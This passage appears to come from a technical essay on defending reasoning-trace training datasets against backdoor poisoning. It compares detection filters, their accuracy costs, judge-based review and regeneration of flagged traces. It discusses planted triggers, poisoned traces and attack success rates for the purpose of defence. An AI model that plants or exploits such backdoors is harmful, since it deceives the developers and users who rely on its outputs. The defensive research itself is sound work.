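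Small differences in the table may be noise. In one FreebaseQA test, GraCeFul deleted all 500 poisoned samples and no clean ones, yet accuracy was 54.6%, compared with 62.3% without a filter. Since no clean data was lost, something else about that training run must have lowered the score by almost eight points. The results have no error bars, and a difference of one or two points between filters could easily arise the same way.

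Removing poisoned samples can leave too little data for training. Wu and colleagues tested GraCeFul on WebQA at increasing poison rates and found that accuracy after filtering was stable at rates below 25% but fell sharply above 30%. They attribute the drop to the smaller number of clean samples left. This would matter little for an attack on 1% of a dataset, but a great deal if the teacher's owner had altered most of the traces.

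Neither group reports a control run that deletes the same number of clean samples at random. Without one, we can measure the total loss from a filter but can't tell whether the filter deleted samples of above-average value.

### Accuracy after rewriting inputs

ONION's losses in the table are much larger, averaging about 14 points. With ONION, the fine-tuned model scored lower on every dataset than the original model had on intact questions. The scores fell because ONION removed words from the questions, not because the training failed. A trivia question often depends on one rare name. Even with ONION, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in 10 of the 16 tests.

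These results are therefore poor evidence of how much harm deleting traces does. A filter that deletes 18% of a dataset doesn't change the remaining traces or users' questions. If a developer instead used ONION to rewrite training traces, removing an unusual symbol from a derivation could make the next line wrong, and the student would train on the error.

Qi and colleagues found a much smaller loss when they introduced ONION. Clean accuracy fell by 0.99 points on average with a tuned threshold. On film reviews, it fell by 2.15 points with the threshold at zero, the setting for developers who have no clean data to tune on. They tested classifiers, and removing a word from a review usually doesn't change whether it is positive or negative. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) also tested classifiers, using a method that removes the words that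 contribute most to a suspicious prediction. This lowered clean accuracy by 1.69 points on average, about 0.1 less than ONION did in the same paper.

But *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* reports a substantial loss from ONION for classifiers too. It attributes the difference to the trigger, because its tests used a single rare word and it describes the original triggers as longer than one token. That explains only part of the difference, since Qi and colleagues also inserted just one word into each film review.

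Qi and colleagues' figures also suggest that the damage is uneven. The classifier got 90.3% of the 1,297 clean reviews that ONION left untouched right. Their figures imply an accuracy of 81.7% on the other 524, which each lost at least one word. They conclude that the number of removed words doesn't seem to correlate with accuracy, but a gap of almost nine points is hard to dismiss.

The missing words may have caused the errors, or reviews with unusual words may be harder to classify in the first place. In "The movie exists for its soccer action and its fine acting", ONION gave "soccer", a rare but meaningful word, a suspicion score of 86.90, almost the same as the 86.88 it gave "mb", a planted trigger in another review.

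### Whether unusual traces are worth more

If flagged samples are also harder, a filter could be deleting the examples that would teach the model most. Vitaly Feldman made a theoretical case for this, known as the long-tail argument, in his work on memorisation. It treats a dataset as a mixture of many narrow types of problem. A few types are common, but many occur only once in the training set. Each rare type makes up little of the test, but together they may make up a lot of it, and the only way to learn a type that occurs once is from that one example.

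Suppose a type that occurs once in training accounts for an average fraction τ₁ of future questions. Ignoring k such examples then costs about kτ₁ in accuracy. We can estimate τ₁ from the dataset with the Good–Turing formula,

τ₁ ≈ 2N₂ / (nN₁),

where n is the number of traces, N₁ the number of types that occur once and N₂ the number that occur twice. With 1,000 traces, 200 types that occur once and 60 that occur twice, τ₁ is 0.06%. A filter that deletes half of the 200 single examples would cost about six percentage points. Deleting 100 traces at random from types with 50 examples each would cost almost nothing.

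This calculation assumes that the student learns each type separately. That is reasonable for facts, such as how a particular reagent behaves, but less so for general habits, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach. A student can learn those habits from a geometry trace and use them in algebra. Six points is therefore probably near the upper end for a dataset meant mainly to teach methods of reasoning.

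"s1: Simple test-time scaling" compared ways of choosing 1,000 traces from a pool of 59,000. The final selection, s1K, combined quality, difficulty and variety of subject, and a model trained on it solved 15 of the 30 AIME24 problems. A model trained on a random selection solved 11, one trained on the longest traces solved 10, and one trained on a selection spread evenly over subjects solved 8. Training on the whole pool produced a model that solved 16, so removing 98% of the traces lowered the score by one to eight problems, depending on which traces remained.

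These differences are uncertain, because a gap of four problems out of 30 could easily be chance. The order also changed on GPQA, where the longest traces did best, at 59.6%, compared with 57.6% for the final selection and 52.0% for the random one. Still, the results give a developer some reason to worry about filtering out difficult traces. The s1K selection favoured questions that two smaller models had failed to answer. Such questions tend to need long traces with several changes of approach, which are the ones most likely to contain an extreme segment score.

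They give less support to the idea that variety alone is valuable, since the selection spread over subjects did worst on AIME24. Guha and colleagues found something similar when they built OpenThoughts3. Choosing questions by difficulty or by the length of a model's answer worked better than choosing them with embeddings, and drawing on more sources didn't help. But a mathematics competition doesn't test chemistry or medicine, so a filter might delete every trace on a rare subject without lowering the scores that developers usually report.

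Deleting data can also improve a model. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated web text reached the same or better accuracy in fewer steps. Removing web text with very high perplexity can also help, because much of it is broken pages or lists of keywords. Both cases are consistent with the long-tail argument, since deduplication leaves other examples of the same type, and broken pages don't belong to any type that a user will ask about.

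Whether removing outliers helps or hurts depends on what the developer has already removed and on the size of the dataset. Once simple rules have caught the loops and cut-off traces, a larger share of the remaining outliers is valuable, so each deletion is more likely to do harm. In a dataset of 5.7 million traces, a deleted trace probably has similar traces left, while in s1K it may be the only example of its type.

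The size of the student model also matters. Chaudhari and colleagues found that training on reasoning traces raised the benchmark scores of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters but lowered those of models with 1.5 to 3 billion. A developer training a very small student might therefore lose nothing on these benchmarks by deleting long traces.

A simple, direct test would be to delete the 5% of s1K with the highest outlier scores from one copy and a random 5% from another, train a student on each, and compare the two students on tests for each subject. The dataset is small enough to repeat the experiment several times, which would be necessary given the unexplained eight-point drop in the GraCeFul run.

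### Alternatives to deletion

A developer can keep flagged traces but reduce their influence by multiplying their training loss by a weight between 0 and 1. In the example with 100,000 traces, a weight of 0.1 recovers the equivalent of about 100 of the 998 flagged clean traces, but also restores a tenth of the 225 flagged poisoned ones. If the effect of poison is proportional to its weight, the student trains on the equivalent of 25 + 22.5 = 47.5 poisoned traces, almost twice as many as after deletion. When the filter is accurate, the recovered clean data is not worth the added poison. When the filter is no better than chance, down-weighting does less harm than deletion, but leaving the data alone would do even less.

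Another option is to review the flagged traces and delete only those that look malicious. If a person needs 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token trace, reviewing the 1,223 traces flagged in this example takes about 306 hours, or nearly eight weeks of full-time work. Reviewing the 180 flagged traces in the 1,000-trace dataset takes 45 hours. Careful reading may take much longer, because the reviewer has to follow graduate-level chemistry to tell a planted claim from an odd but valid one.

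A language-model judge is faster, but every poisoned trace it approves goes back into the training set. The table applies the rates that Chaudhari and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro to the 1,223 flagged traces. Its figures hold only if the judge is as accurate on flagged traces as on others.

| Second stage | Clean traces deleted | Poisoned traces left |
|---|---|---|
| None (delete everything flagged) | 998 | 25 |
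| Judge, appended poison (41% TPR, 14% FPR) | 140 | 158 |
| Judge, merged poison (18% TPR, 14% FPR) | 140 | 210 |
| Judge, stricter cut-off (4% TPR, 2% FPR) | 20 | 241 |

The judge restores most of the flagged clean traces, but also most of the poisoned ones. Review is worthwhile only if the reviewer recognises poison much more reliably than this judge does. A person might do so by noticing the same fictional book title in several flagged traces, which the judge could not do because it rated each trace separately.

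A developer might also try to repair the trained model instead of filtering its data. Chaudhari and colleagues tried this on a poisoned 3-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one of two responses. They used 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. After two epochs, the attack success rate fell from 60% to 51%, but accuracy on MATH-500 also fell, from 63.8% to 51.2%. They suggest that the new data conflicted with the traces the model had learned from, so the model lost good reasoning along with the planted behaviour.

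Stopping training early has a similar drawback. In the same study, attack success and benchmark scores rose together and levelled off after three or four epochs, so the model never learned to reason well before it learned the attack.

Replacing each flagged trace with a new one from a trusted teacher for the same question avoids more of these problems. If the poisoning is clean-label, the developer can reuse the question and check the new trace against the known answer. The dataset keeps its rare questions, which addresses much of the long-tail concern. At 5,000 tokens per trace, replacing 1,223 traces requires generating about 6 million tokens, compared with 500 million for the whole dataset.

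Regeneration may even help when the question contains a trigger, because the new trace pairs the trigger with normal behaviour. Souly and colleagues found that similar contradicting samples weakened a planted behaviour. The benefit of regeneration is an inference, and no one seems to have tested it on reasoning traces.

But the developer needs a teacher that is both trustworthy and good enough. A developer who could run such a teacher cheaply would have little reason to download traces from a stranger. A weaker teacher may fail on the hardest flagged questions, and if the developer drops those, the dataset again loses difficult examples. New traces from another teacher will also differ in style from the original traces.

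Computing the scores takes a small part of the total time. The table gives times per sample on the same poisoned version of CoQA, whose samples average fewer than 500 tokens. The two studies used different equipment and training code, which may explain why their times differ.

| Filter | Zhao and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GradSentry | 0.04 seconds | – |
| GraCeFul | 0.12 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
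| CUBE | 0.15 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

*Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* gives an average of 1.52 seconds per text for ONION.

If GradSentry's running time grows in proportion to trace length, scoring a 5,000-token trace would take about 0.4 seconds, and scoring 100,000 of them would take about 11 hours. Training on 100,000 traces would take over 1,300 processor-hours, based on the 48 processor-seconds per trace calculated from the s1K run of Chaudhari and colleagues. Scoring every trace would add about 1% to the training time, although the two figures come from models of different sizes.
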